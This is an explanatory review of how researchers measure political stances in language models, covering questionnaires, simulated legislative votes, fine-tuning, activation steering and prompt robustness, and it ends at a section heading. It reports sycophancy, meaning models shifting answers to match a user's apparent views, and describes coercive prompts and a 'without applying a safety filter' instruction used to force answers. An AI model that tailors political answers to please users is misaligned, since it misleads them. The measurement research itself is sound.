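# Methods for studying political opinions in large language models: prompting, fine-tuning and activation probing

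## What could it mean for a language model to have a political opinion?

Large language models are the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Some of the text they produce favors one side on taxes, immigration or which party governs better. Researchers in computer science and political science have tried to measure which side it favors and how firmly. They mostly use one of three methods: asking a model questions, training it on politically slanted text and observing how it changes, or reading the numbers it computes internally while processing a sentence.

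The results are hard to compare, partly because the word "opinion" covers several things that usually go together in a person. Someone who believes that the rich pay too much tax will probably say so in a survey, argue for it in conversation and stick to it when a friend objects. A language model can give the same survey answer without doing the other two. This report therefore uses two narrower terms. A *political stance* is a position for or against a policy, party or value, as expressed in a model's output. *Elicitation* is any procedure that gets a model to express a political stance.

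### Why people measure it

One worry is that voters who look up candidates with chatbots get partisan talking points presented as neutral news summaries, as two news researchers argued in Politico magazine (quoted in Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?*, 2026). On the separate question of whether language models change people's minds, *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites Ju and colleagues and Potter and colleagues for the estimate that about a fifth of users can shift their values after interacting with a model. This estimate is a reason to look closely at the effect on voters, but it doesn't show that their votes change.

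Political scientists have their own reason to worry about political slant in language models, because they now use the models in their research and a slant could distort the results. *Political-LLM* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists election prediction, sentiment analysis and policy assessment among the uses, and reports that publications on language models and political science rose by more than 300% between 2020 and 2024.

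There is also a public dispute about bias in language models. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that a Pentagon memo of 20 October 2026 gave contracting staff templates for enforcing a 2025 executive order that requires language models bought by US federal agencies to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that a contract clause from the General Services Administration, a federal purchasing agency, effective 19 October, drops most of that language but reserves the government's right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content".

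Others object to officials judging the matter at all. The FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, proposed that undisclosed ideological distortion of AI outputs could count as deceiving consumers. Noble and Tsukayama (2026) replied in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. The dispute also extends beyond left and right. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a study in which major models were likely to refuse to criticise restrictive leaders around the world.

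### How a language model comes to produce an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program then picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Suppose the text ends with "The rich are too highly taxed. Agree or disagree? Answer:". The network might give "Disagree" a probability of 0.7 and "Agree" a probability of 0.2, with the rest spread over other tokens. If the program picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities, the same model will answer "Agree" about one time in five. Each answer is one sample from this distribution, so researchers who ask only once can easily miss the variation.

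Training sets those probabilities. In pretraining, an automatic procedure adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its calculations, so that it gets better at predicting the next token in a very large body of text. That text includes free-market op-eds and trade-union pamphlets, and a model that has only been pretrained can continue either in the appropriate style. It may still produce some views more often than others, because those views appear more often in the text, either overall or after certain openings.

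Developers then train the model further to turn it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses. Preference training usually follows, in which people or another model compare two responses to the same request and the developer trains the model towards the better one. One method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the other.

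The examples and comparisons used in this later training reflect people's judgments about tone, safety and when to hold back. Hu and colleagues found that Llama3-8B, a small model whose weights Meta has published, tends to answer "neutral" when asked about its political opinions. The later training is the most likely source of this tendency.

The most important distinction for the methods is between prompt, weights and activations. The prompt is the model's input text, including any instructions that the company running the assistant adds without showing the user. The weights stay the same between conversations until someone trains the model again. An *activation* is the vector (list of numbers) that a part of the network computes while processing a text. It depends on both the prompt and the weights, so a new text produces new activations.

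The network is a stack of layers, often a few dozen, that process the text in sequence. Each layer contains attention heads, small units that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, so that the vector for "taxed" can reflect who is being taxed. Each token has a running vector, called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its results.

### Four things a study may measure

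A researcher can ask a model whether it agrees that the rich are too highly taxed as a *forced choice*, instructing it to pick one of the listed answers, say from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The answers are easy to count, but they record what the model produces when the format allows nothing else, so a model that would otherwise have set out both sides is still counted as having picked an answer.

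People rarely use a chat assistant like that. They ask for a summary of a tax bill or help with a class debate, and they get an *open-ended response*, free text written without a list of answers to pick from. Slant in such text comes from which facts it includes and emphasizes. One summary might open with the large share of income tax that top earners pay, another with the low rates that some billionaires pay on their gains in wealth. Both can be accurate, and neither includes an explicit opinion.

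To catch this kind of slant, a tester might request one speech for higher taxes on the rich and one for lower taxes, then compare their length, warmth and quality of argument. Under the US guidance for federal buyers in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), an agency may request the results of bias evaluations from a vendor, such as tests that use prompt pairs on political topics.

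Studies also measure how easily a stance changes. Two models may both disagree with the proposition, but one may stop disagreeing once the user mentions running a hedge fund. Researchers call this *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to fit its answers to the user's apparent beliefs or wishes. Further training can also change a stance. Agiza, Mostagir and Reda, whose work Hu and colleagues summarise, applied DPO to identical models using left-leaning and right-leaning data, about 5,000 items by Hu's count, and produced two models with opposing preferences. A stance that changes this easily is still a stance, but it is a poor guide to how the model will answer the next user or how its next version will answer.

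A separate possibility is that a model represents political content internally. To find such a representation, researchers look for a regular difference between the model's activations for sentences that say the rich pay too much tax and for sentences that say they pay too little. Finding one does not establish that the model prefers either view. A network has to distinguish a socialist speech from a conservative one to predict the next word of either, and it would need to do so just as much if its own answers were perfectly even-handed.

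These four approaches can give different results for the same model. If an assistant picks "disagree" when forced to agree or disagree that the rich pay too much tax, a forced-choice study would report a left-leaning model. The same assistant might write balanced summaries of tax bills, so a study of summaries would report a neutral one. If it switches to "agree" when a user complains about taxes, a study of user influence would find no fixed position. Its activations might also separate left-wing from right-wing sentences almost without error, but this would show only that the network can tell the two sides apart.

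That assistant is invented, but Hu and colleagues produced a similar gap between a real model's internal activations and its output, on nearly the same question. They asked Mistral-7B, another small open model, whether raising taxes on the rich to provide for the poor has a positive or a negative social impact, and decoded the five most likely next tokens at each layer. Without intervention, the model leaned towards "positive". When they added a right-leaning vector to the activations in layers 15 to 25, "negative" moved up, but "subject" displaced it in the last two layers. That token can begin a reply saying that the question is subjective and the model can't answer it.

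A user would then see a refusal to take sides, although earlier layers had leaned clearly one way. Because the researchers introduced that lean themselves, their experiment is good evidence that late layers can override an earlier tendency, but much weaker evidence that an unmodified model has a hidden one.

### Which left, and which right?

Any of these measurements needs a scale. The simplest is a single left-right axis, on which agreeing that the rich are too highly taxed moves the score to the right. This works badly for anyone who is left-wing on one issue and right-wing on another. Hu and colleagues cite an example from the Political Compass website, France's National Front, which people commonly describe as far right but which supports left-leaning economic policies. A single score would either leave out the party's left-leaning or right-leaning positions, or average them and wrongly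 make the party look moderate.

The Political Compass Test (PCT), a 62-item questionnaire, therefore gives two scores, an economic one from left to right and a social one from libertarian to authoritarian. "The rich are too highly taxed" is one of its items. An online quiz called 8values has four axes:

- economic: equality against markets
- diplomatic: globe against nation
- civil: liberty against authority
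- societal: progress against tradition

Hu's team built its data on these four and labelled the first pole of each as left and the second as right.

Those labels are conventions, and some fit poorly. The team puts gun policy on the civil axis, with liberty as the left pole, although in the United States it is mostly the right that defends gun ownership in the name of liberty. Averaging the axes into one can also hide disagreement. A free-marketeer who wants the state to stay out of both business and private life is right on the economy and left on social questions, while a devout trade unionist may be the reverse. If positive scores mean right, the free-marketeer might score +0.6 on the economy and −0.6 on society, and the trade unionist the opposite. Both would average zero and look identical on a single axis, even though they disagree about nearly everything.

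The same problem can arise when training texts are labelled only "left" and "right", because the method then picks up a mixture of economics, religion and national feeling in unknown proportions. *Separability* is the extent to which a method can measure or change one political dimension without the others.

Political scientists use DW-NOMINATE to score US lawmakers' ideology from their roll-call votes instead of their answers to questions. The method places legislators who vote alike close together, and its main dimension runs from roughly −1 for the most liberal members to +1 for the most conservative. Its advantage over a quiz is that nobody has to decide beforehand which policies count as left.

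But a language model doesn't vote, so the score can't describe it directly. Researchers instead use the score to label lawmakers, then check whether a model's text or activations about those lawmakers match the labels. The scale also reflects American party conflict, so it has no obvious place for a party like the National Front.

### Three ways of finding out

Prompting changes only the input text. Researchers give a model questionnaire items or everyday requests and score its responses. Anyone with a chat window can do this, and according to Hu and colleagues, most studies of models' politics use this method.

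Fine-tuning changes a model's weights. Researchers train the model on politically slanted examples, using supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or direct preference optimization (DPO), and compare its answers before and after. The comparison shows how easily a stance changes, and whether training on one topic, such as taxes, also shifts the answers on another, such as immigration.

Activation probing studies a model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Researchers feed in statements whose political leaning they know and train a *linear probe*, a linear model that predicts a label such as left or right from the activations. They can also derive a *concept vector*, a direction in activation space that represents a concept such as economic left versus economic right. To test whether that direction influences the output, they can add or remove the vector while the model generates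 text, which is called *steering*.

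## How does a questionnaire place a model on a political scale?

To get a political score from a model, a researcher chooses a set of statements, puts each one into a prompt, reads the model's answer, converts it into a number and adds up the numbers. The choices at each step affect the score. The Political Compass Test (PCT) is a good example of this process because so many studies use it.

### From a statement to a score

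The PCT has 62 one-sentence statements, such as "all authority should be questioned". *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) counts 18 on personal social values, 14 on the economy, 12 on wider society, seven on the respondent's country and the world, six on sex and five on religion. The possible answers to each statement are "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" and "strongly agree", with no neutral option.

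The prompt template adds the four answers and an instruction to choose one. Researchers often send each statement in a separate conversation, as in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. People who take the test, by contrast, remember their earlier answers and may adjust later ones to look consistent.

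A researcher can then let the model write text, match that text to one of the options, and repeat the question to see how much the answer varies. With access to token probabilities, the researcher can read this variation directly. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, run the model once per prompt, keep only the values for the four answer tokens and rescale them into probabilities that add up to 1. This avoids sampling noise, but it also hides refusals. If a model gives a 95% probability to a token that begins a refusal, the procedure still builds a complete set of answers from what is left.

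The two ways of reading an answer can produce different scores. Suppose that for "The rich are too highly taxed" the four answers are worth −0.6, −0.2, +0.2 and +0.6 economic points, and that a model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. Recording only the most likely answer adds −0.6 to the model's total, while weighting every answer by its probability adds −0.3, which is half as far left.

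The PCT's economic and social scores are weighted sums of such numbers, and each score ranges from −10 to +10. The publisher keeps the weights secret. Debevc and colleagues worked them out by submitting 372 randomly completed questionnaires to the website and fitting a linear model to most of the returned scores. The model's typical error on the 50 questionnaires they held back was about 0.003 points.

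Of the 62 statements, 18 count only towards the economic score and 43 only towards the social score. One statement, about restricting multinationals' ability to create monopolies, counts towards neither. The economic score depends on fewer statements, so each has a larger effect. Changing an answer from one extreme to the other moves the economic score by an average of 1.11 points for an economic statement, and the social score by 0.47 points for a social one. The variances that Debevc and colleagues calculate imply that a single set of random answers would typically score about 2 points from the centre on the economic axis and 1.2 points on the social axis. An economic score of −1.5 from one run is therefore very weak evidence of a leaning.

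Random answers average out to the centre over many runs, so a central score is hard to interpret. The model may hold moderate positions, hold strong positions that cancel out, or be answering at random. Gemma 3 1B, a very small Google model, scores near the centre, but Debevc and colleagues found that half of its answers pointed left, as expected by chance. For the 27-billion-parameter version, 71% of economic answers pointed left. Answering habits unrelated to politics can also move a score away from the centre. For example, a model that always picked the first option would score more than 4 points from the centre on the social axis.

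### Comparing a model with survey respondents

The PCT's designers chose where its centre is, and there is no reason to expect the average voter to be there. A different design compares a model's answers with those of real people. It goes back to *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), which used 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 US polls by the Pew Research Center. For each question, the polls provided the answers of the general public and of 60 demographic groups, including Democrats, Republicans and people over 65.

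Researchers gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs questions that people had already answered, and read the probability each model assigned to each answer letter. They compared a probability of 0.7 for "A", for example, with the share of people who had chosen A. They left refusals out of the comparison and analysed them separately.

A measure of the distance between two sets of shares should take the order of the answers into account. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is closer to the group than one that answers "not at all". Under many standard measures, both models would be equally wrong. Santurkar and colleagues therefore used the *Wasserstein distance*, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the share of answers moved multiplied by the number of steps. This is easy to calculate for ordered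 answers. Each distribution's shares are added up to each point on the scale, and the distance is the sum of the gaps between the two running totals.

Here is an example with invented numbers for "The rich are too highly taxed":

| | Strongly disagree | Disagree | Agree | Strongly agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Democrats | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Republicans | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
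| Model | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

The running totals after the first three answers are 0.70, 0.90 and 1.00 for the model and 0.50, 0.80 and 0.95 for Democrats. The differences are 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, which add up to a distance of 0.35. The Republican totals are 0.10, 0.40 and 0.80, so their distance from the model is 0.60 + 0.50 + 0.20 = 1.30.

Santurkar and colleagues convert the distance into an alignment score between 0 and 1. They divide it by its largest possible value (the number of answers minus one, so 3 here), subtract the result from 1 and average over all questions. For this question alone, the model's alignment is 0.88 with Democrats and 0.57 with Republicans.

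However, the score doesn't separate the direction of a model's answers from their spread. A model that always answered "strongly disagree" would have an alignment of 0.75 with the Democrats in the table, even though its answers wouldn't vary as a group's do. A model that chose among the four answers with equal probability would also score 0.75, even though it wouldn't be expressing a position.

Something similar happened with the real models. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which was trained on human feedback, was closer to liberals (0.721) than to conservatives (0.683). But ada, a small OpenAI model with only pretraining, matched liberals better, at 0.798. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of the probability on one option, as if every liberal gave the same answer. Comparing one model's scores across groups is more informative than looking at a single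 score.

Each of the 60 groups matched the US public better than any of the nine models did. The models with only pretraining were closest to moderates and people on lower incomes, while OpenAI's further-trained models were closer to liberal, well-educated and wealthy respondents. This pattern didn't hold for every topic. On religion, for example, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 aligned best with conservatives.

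### Asking a model to vote

Surveys still depend on someone's choice of questions. Parliaments produce a much longer list of political decisions and record who supported each one.

In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 43 models on 1,221 floor votes held in the US Congress since 2007. They told each model to pretend to be a member of the House of Representatives, described each bill and asked for "yay", "nay" or "abstain". They then combined the answers with the voting records of 1,327 legislators and ran W-NOMINATE, a method closely related to DW-NOMINATE, to place models and legislators on the same scale.

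On the main dimension, which separates Democrats from Republicans, the models spanned nearly the whole gap between the two parties. GPT 5.4 was among the most conservative and Llama 3.2 1B among the most liberal. Llama's placement may be unreliable, because it is by far the smallest model in the sample and was the only one whose answers changed a lot when the researchers shuffled the options. A position in the middle of the scale is also ambiguous. Members of Congress usually vote with their party, so a model that judges each bill by its description may land between the parties even if it holds no moderate views.

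Aldahoul and colleagues also report that the models are liberal on a second dimension, related to civil rights. But they describe most models as above the Republicans on this axis, whose upper end they call conservative. Because of this inconsistency, the first dimension is safer to rely on.

The same team compared models with Supreme Court justices on 1,749 cases and with voters on 46 questions from a survey of 60,000 Americans. Every model scored to the left of the court's moderate conservatives, John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy. On the voter questions, every model was on the Democratic side, and some, including GPT-4o, were further left than the average strong Democrat. There were large differences between issues that can't be seen in the overall scores. Mistral Large, for example, was liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing.

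Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, used a similar method with 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish motions. They removed the introductions, which often contain persuasive language, and asked models to vote for or against the action each motion proposed. Most of the models were small or older, such as Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini.

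To make the results readable, the researchers placed the models on two axes from the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists rate European parties. One axis runs from economic left to right, and the other from green, alternative and libertarian to traditional, authoritarian and nationalist. The researchers trained a regression to predict each party's expert ratings from its votes, then applied it to the models' votes. When they tested the regression by leaving out one party at a time, its predictions accounted for 81% to 97% of the variation in the ratings.

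In all three countries the models clustered tightly, in a position the team describes as centre-left and socially progressive. "Socially progressive" fits the Dutch results badly, because the models scored about 5 to 6 on the social axis, in the middle of the scale, while the progressive Dutch parties scored about 1 to 2. The regression was fitted to at most 15 parties, all of which vote in recognisably partisan ways, and it isn't clear how well it works for a voter that doesn't.

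A simple count of matching votes avoids this problem and gives a clearer result. The models agreed most with left-wing and green parties and least with right-conservative and far-right ones, such as the Dutch PVV and Spain's Vox. In another test, Chen and colleagues added a party's name to the prompt without changing the motion. Most models became less willing to support a motion when the prompt attributed it to a right-wing party. The main test didn't name any parties, so this effect can't explain the pattern of agreement there.

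### From Rozado's 24 models to later ones

The best-known questionnaire results come from *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024). Between December 2023 and January 2024, Rozado gave 24 chat models 11 political orientation tests, running each test ten times per model. The tests included the PCT, 8values and a Pew quiz that sorts Americans into political types. A script randomly chose the wording around each statement from a list, and GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the replies to the allowed answers. If a reply didn't fit any of them, the script sent the statement again, up to ten times.

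On the PCT, the chat models averaged −3.69 on the economic axis and −4.19 on the social axis, which is moderately left and libertarian. Most of the other tests also put most models left of centre. The exception was the Nolan Test, which classified most of them as centrist. Rozado had no explanation for this result.

Rozado also tested five base models, which had been pretrained but not trained as assistants. They scored close to the centre, which could mean that the leaning comes from the later training, but Rozado rightly called this part of the study inconclusive. The base models gave invalid replies 42% of the time, compared with 11% for the chat models. When GPT-3.5 Turbo did assign a base model's reply to an answer, its choice matched Rozado's own reading only 56% of the time, compared with 93% for chat models. The base models' scores also looked much like those produced by random answers.

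Aldahoul and colleagues later got more usable answers from three base models by asking each survey question ten times, five of them with the options reversed. They dropped a fourth, Mistral Nemo, because it always chose the first option. Two of the three were near the political centre on both surveys, and the third, Llama 3.1 70B, was already on the Democratic side on one of them. The versions with assistant training were all close to strong Democrats, so most of the leaning in these three families seems to appear after pretraining.

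Newer chat models still lean the same way. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 of them, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found 96% in the PCT's libertarian-left quadrant. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), GPT-4.1 scored −8.38 on the economic axis and −8.10 on the social one, about twice as far from zero as Rozado's averages. That study read token probabilities instead of written replies and reported a single model instead of an average, so the difference doesn't show that models have moved left. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) used a simpler scale from −2 to +2 and measured default PCT scores between −1.23 and −0.42 for six models.

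Findings differ on whether larger models lean further left. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, used the Wahl-O-Mat, a German questionnaire that matches voters with parties, and found the strongest leaning towards left-wing parties in larger models. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, found that size predicted little. Debevc and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the German result. In both model families they tested, the larger models' answers pointed in the same direction more often, while the smallest models were close to guessing. Part of what looks like a stronger leaning may therefore be a better ability to answer the questions.

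### Does agreement between the tests make them valid?

Röttger and colleagues compared PCT scores to a spinning arrow because the scores change with the prompt. Rozado replied that models scored in a similar political direction across tests and repeated runs. This is a reasonable defence against the claim that the scores are random, since random answers would put models near the centre. The agreement across tests also makes it unlikely that one test's peculiar weights are responsible.

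But tests can agree because they share a flaw. Nearly all of them present short, general statements with a fixed list of answers. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites the Political Compass Test's similarity to other multiple-choice tests as a reason for using it. If this format shifts models' answers to the left, more tests with the same format will repeat the error.

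The best check on forced-choice results is to use a different format. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) measured which arguments eight models included in free-text responses, which they put first and which they developed at length. All eight were left-libertarian on all three measures. The leaning was sometimes slight. Grok 4, for example, opened with a left-wing argument in 52.3% of its responses on economic questions. Still, the results are good evidence that forced choice doesn't create the direction of the leaning by itself.

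Even tests with the same format don't always measure the same thing. Sakhawat and colleagues gave their models the PCT, 8values and the SapplyValues quiz. The three economic scores agreed closely, with correlations above 0.9. But the PCT's social score correlated strongly (0.72) with SapplyValues' progressive-conservative scale and hardly at all (0.03) with its authority-liberty scale. The team concluded that the PCT's social axis reflects cultural attitudes more than views about authority.

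That may be right, but their correlations could also mean that the SapplyValues authority scale is the faulty one. It agrees with neither of the other two, while the PCT's social score correlates at 0.74 with the 8values scale for liberty against authority. Either way, two tests meant to measure authority can rank the same models in unrelated orders.

Results disagree more when the questions become more concrete. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models Smartvote, a Swiss questionnaire for voters, and the models agreed most with left-wing parties. Barmettler then asked leading models how they would vote in 48 real Swiss referendums. Eight gave enough answers to analyse, and most of these had the highest agreement with centrist or centre-right parties. A model's position on the questionnaire didn't predict its votes (correlation −0.25, not statistically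 significant).

One possible reason is that left-wing parties more often recommend a yes. A model that tends to reject change will then look centrist or conservative, even if its other answers support the left's aims. Grok 4.20 voted yes in only 3 of the 48 referendums and rejected progressive and conservative proposals at almost the same rate. The study tested eight models and switched from four answer options to two, so it can't determine how large the shift is, but it casts doubt on using questionnaire scores to predict decisions.

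The rankings in Aldahoul and colleagues' study are just as unstable. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models on the votes in Congress and among the most liberal on the voter survey, while Phi 3.5 MoE showed the reverse pattern. This may be partly because the prompts asked the models to act as a legislator in one case and a voter in the other. The direction in which models lean is much better established than how far they lean or which is further left.

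## Do the answers survive a change of wording, format or language?

A model's political score means little unless the researcher knows how much it varies with the prompt. Röttger and colleagues argued this in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, which begins with a review of earlier work. By February 2024, they had found 12 papers that gave the PCT to language models. Ten used prompts designed to make the model pick one of the four answers, and only three tested robustness in any way beyond repeating the same prompt. All 12 tested a version of GPT-3.5 and only five tested any other model, so much of the apparent evidence about language models in general came from one product.

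### Forcing a model to choose

The team first gave ten models all 62 statements with the four answers listed but no instruction to pick one, and counted a reply as valid if it chose exactly one answer. Two versions of Mistral 7B gave valid replies 76% and 71% of the time, and Llama 2 13B did so 45% of the time. Three of the four GPT models gave no valid replies, and the fourth gave one.

Two of the researchers then read 100 of the invalid replies. Of these, 95 included an explicit statement that the model couldn't express an opinion. But 63 replies contained arguments for both sides, 22 contained arguments for one side and only six were refusals to answer.

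Next came five levels of pressure, each adding to the one before:

1. no instruction to choose
2. an instruction to answer only with the label
3. a statement that the model has to pick one of the four options
4. a warning that the user will otherwise lose their job
5. a warning that the user's grandmother will also die

Under every instruction, at least 81% of GPT-3.5's answers were valid, while almost none of GPT-4's were. The Llama 2 models complied with plain instructions but not when the prompt mentioned lost jobs or dead grandmothers. The choice of instruction therefore determines which models a study can score, but these results don't measure whether a firmer instruction moves a model to the left or the right.

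### Changing a verb

For the paraphrase test, Röttger and colleagues kept two models that complied well, Mistral 7B and a version of GPT-3.5. They wrote ten versions of the opening question and left the rest of the prompt unchanged, including the warning about the lost job. GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic axis and −1.9 on the social axis when asked how it "perceives" the statements, but −3.2 and −4.4 when told to "state" its opinion. Mistral scored −3.6 and −5.2 when asked for its "perspective", but −6.0 and −3.5 when asked how it "perceives" the statements. Each shift is about 3 points, more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the PCT website's chart for the 2020 election.

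Paraphrasing also changed individual answers. GPT-3.5 agreed with 23 of the 62 statements under some paraphrases and disagreed with them under others, and Mistral did the same with 14. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view".

Some of these contradictions may come from near-ties between answers. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model samples tokens, to zero, so the model always chose the most likely token. If a model gives "agree" a probability of 0.51 under one wording and 0.49 under another, its probabilities have hardly changed but the recorded answer reverses. Debevc and colleagues later tested four larger models and found that lowering the temperature reduced the variation for a given prompt but increased the differences between prompts, so the total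 variation stayed roughly the same. A model at temperature zero can therefore look consistent when it is tested with only one prompt.

### Writing instead of choosing

In their last experiment, Röttger and colleagues replaced the four options with tasks such as writing a blog post or answering a podcast host, but still told the model to take a clear stance, which few ordinary requests do. GPT-4 then classified each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither, and its labels matched human labels at least 99% of the time. The majority answer changed from agreement in multiple choice to disagreement in free text on 19 statements for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, and did not change the other way on any statement.

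About two-thirds of the economic changes went from left to right, and most of the social changes went towards the libertarian side. The team describes the free-text answers as more right-leaning and libertarian, but a simpler explanation is that the models may just have been more inclined to disagree. A left-leaning model mostly agrees with left-wing statements, so if it starts disagreeing more often with all kinds of statements, its economic score will move to the right. On the social axis, disagreement is the libertarian answer to most statements.

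Newer models don't show the same rightward shift. Debevc and colleagues had Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models answer in free text and then pick the option that best matched their own text. Compared with choosing directly, this moved economic scores 0.65 points to the left on average, or 1.91 points when Qwen models used their reasoning mode. Only 12 prompts per model matched exactly across the two formats, and the 0.65-point difference could be due to chance.

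The position of an answer in the list can also matter. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that reversing the answer scale changed a small model's average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual remedy is to ask in both orders and average the results, as in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*. Debevc and colleagues used four arrangements, reversing the order of the answers, the labels (such as A to D), both or neither. A model that always picks the first option, or always picks "A", then gets an average score at the centre of the scale. Averaging doesn't remove a tendency to agree, because "agree" means the same thing wherever it appears in the list.

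### Are newer models more stable?

The models in the original critique date from 2023, and some later ones give steadier answers. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, reworded the PCT statements themselves by machine-translating them into German and back. Answers to the original and reworded English statements correlated at 0.81 for GPT-3.5 and 0.95 for GPT-5.2. Even so, the economic scores of four of their five models moved between 0.9 and 2.5 points to the right. A few changed answers can cause such a shift, because the answer to one economic statement can move the score by more than a point.

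Stability also depends on the test. GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on more than a third of the PCT, but it rarely changed its vote when Chen and colleagues reworded their prompts about parliamentary motions. GPT-4o mini rarely did either, and although smaller models sometimes did, the overall pattern of agreement with parties held. Answers on motions may be more stable because a motion proposes a specific action, while a statement like "all authority should be questioned" can be interpreted in many ways.

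Debevc and colleagues published the most systematic test in September 2026. They gave the PCT to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in 14 languages, and varied the introduction, the wording of the instruction, the answer labels, the option order and whether the question or the options came first. They also ran each model at three levels of numerical precision. There were too many combinations to test them all, so they drew 300 for each model and precision level using Latin hypercube sampling, which makes each setting appear about equally often. Each language, for example, came up about 21 times.

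Language was among the largest influences on scores, often shifting them by 0.5 to 0.8 points. Instruction wording, answer labels and option order also mattered, while numerical precision mattered least. One introduction told the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". When the models were tested in English and wrote a reply before choosing, this introduction moved the social score 0.6 to 3.1 points in the authoritarian direction for all 12 combinations of model and reasoning mode.

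When answers are random, the economic score varies more than the social score, even though it depends on only 18 statements and the social score depends on 43. This is because each economic answer moves its score about 2.4 times as far, and variance grows with the square of that distance. Debevc and colleagues found that the actual models had similar total variance on both axes, because their economic answers were less sensitive to the remaining differences between prompts.

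A stance on a single issue can shift more easily because it lacks such averaging. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh et al., 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5, on 24 issues, most of them international. It compared each model's direct answer with its answers after a counterargument, after arguments for both sides, after a reformulated question and, where possible, in local languages. The stance never changed in 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue. Mistral 7B's stance changed on 19 issues and Grok-3-mini's on five. DeepSeek's answers supported Chinese rule in Tibet under every method, but its answer on human rights violations in Xinjiang changed under two.

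Not all of the other 98 combinations show instability. A model that changes its answer after a counterargument may be responding to the argument. One pair of questions was whether Palestinians, and then whether Israelis, are entitled to their land, and a model can answer yes to both without contradicting itself. The team also ran each prompt only once, at a temperature of 0.9, so some of the changes are probably due to chance.

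### Changing the language

Alali and colleagues asked about seven disputes between countries with different languages, putting each question in both languages. The stance reversed in 36.7% of cases. GPT-4o mini, for example, sided with Greece over the Aegean islands when asked in Greek and with Turkey when asked in Turkish. Training text in each language may contain more of that country's arguments, but the researchers had no way to check this.

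On general political questions, changing the language affects how models rank against each other more than which side they fall on. Levy Yeyati and colleagues gave the PCT to five models in English, Spanish and French, and 14 of the 15 results were left-libertarian. The exception was GPT-3.5 in French, which scored (−0.9, 0.3), compared with (−5.7, −3.9) in English. GPT-5.2, by contrast, scored 1.7 points further left in French than in English. Four or five of the ten pairwise rankings reversed relative to English, although some of those models were almost tied.

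A poor translation could produce such shifts, so the team repeated the test with independent machine translations, and 12 of the 13 clearest shifts remained. Rewording changed the results more, and GPT-3.5's 2.1-point shift to the right in Spanish disappeared. The team also cites Weeber and colleagues, who found very few significant differences between five western European languages on voting-advice questions. Language does affect the answers, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the test.

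Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, looked for the same effect in free text. They had each of 11 models write ten passages for, ten against and ten neutral on each of 14 topics in each of 16 languages. Separate embedding models turned the passages into vectors, and a classifier trained to distinguish the passages for from those against then scored the neutral ones between −1 and +1. Because each model's own passages define its scale, the score shows whether its "neutral" text is closer to its passages for or against, but not whether that text leans left or right.

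Differences between models, languages and topics accounted for only 12% of the variance. Of that share, 62% came from language, mostly in combination with topic, and 12% from the choice of model. Swapping neutral phrases such as "about" and "regarding" moved the neutral passages by 0.163, compared with 0.284 for changing the language and 0.085 for changing the model.

The remaining 88% of the variance was between passages on the same topic, by the same model and in the same language. Amayuelas and colleagues attribute it to prompt wording because it barely fell at temperature zero. This is only partly convincing, because the prompts also differed in genre and in the aspect of the topic they asked about, and at most 45% of this variation was a prompt effect shared across models. The rest could come from models reacting differently to the same prompt, or from noise in a classifier trained on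 20 passages.

### Reporting a range instead of a point

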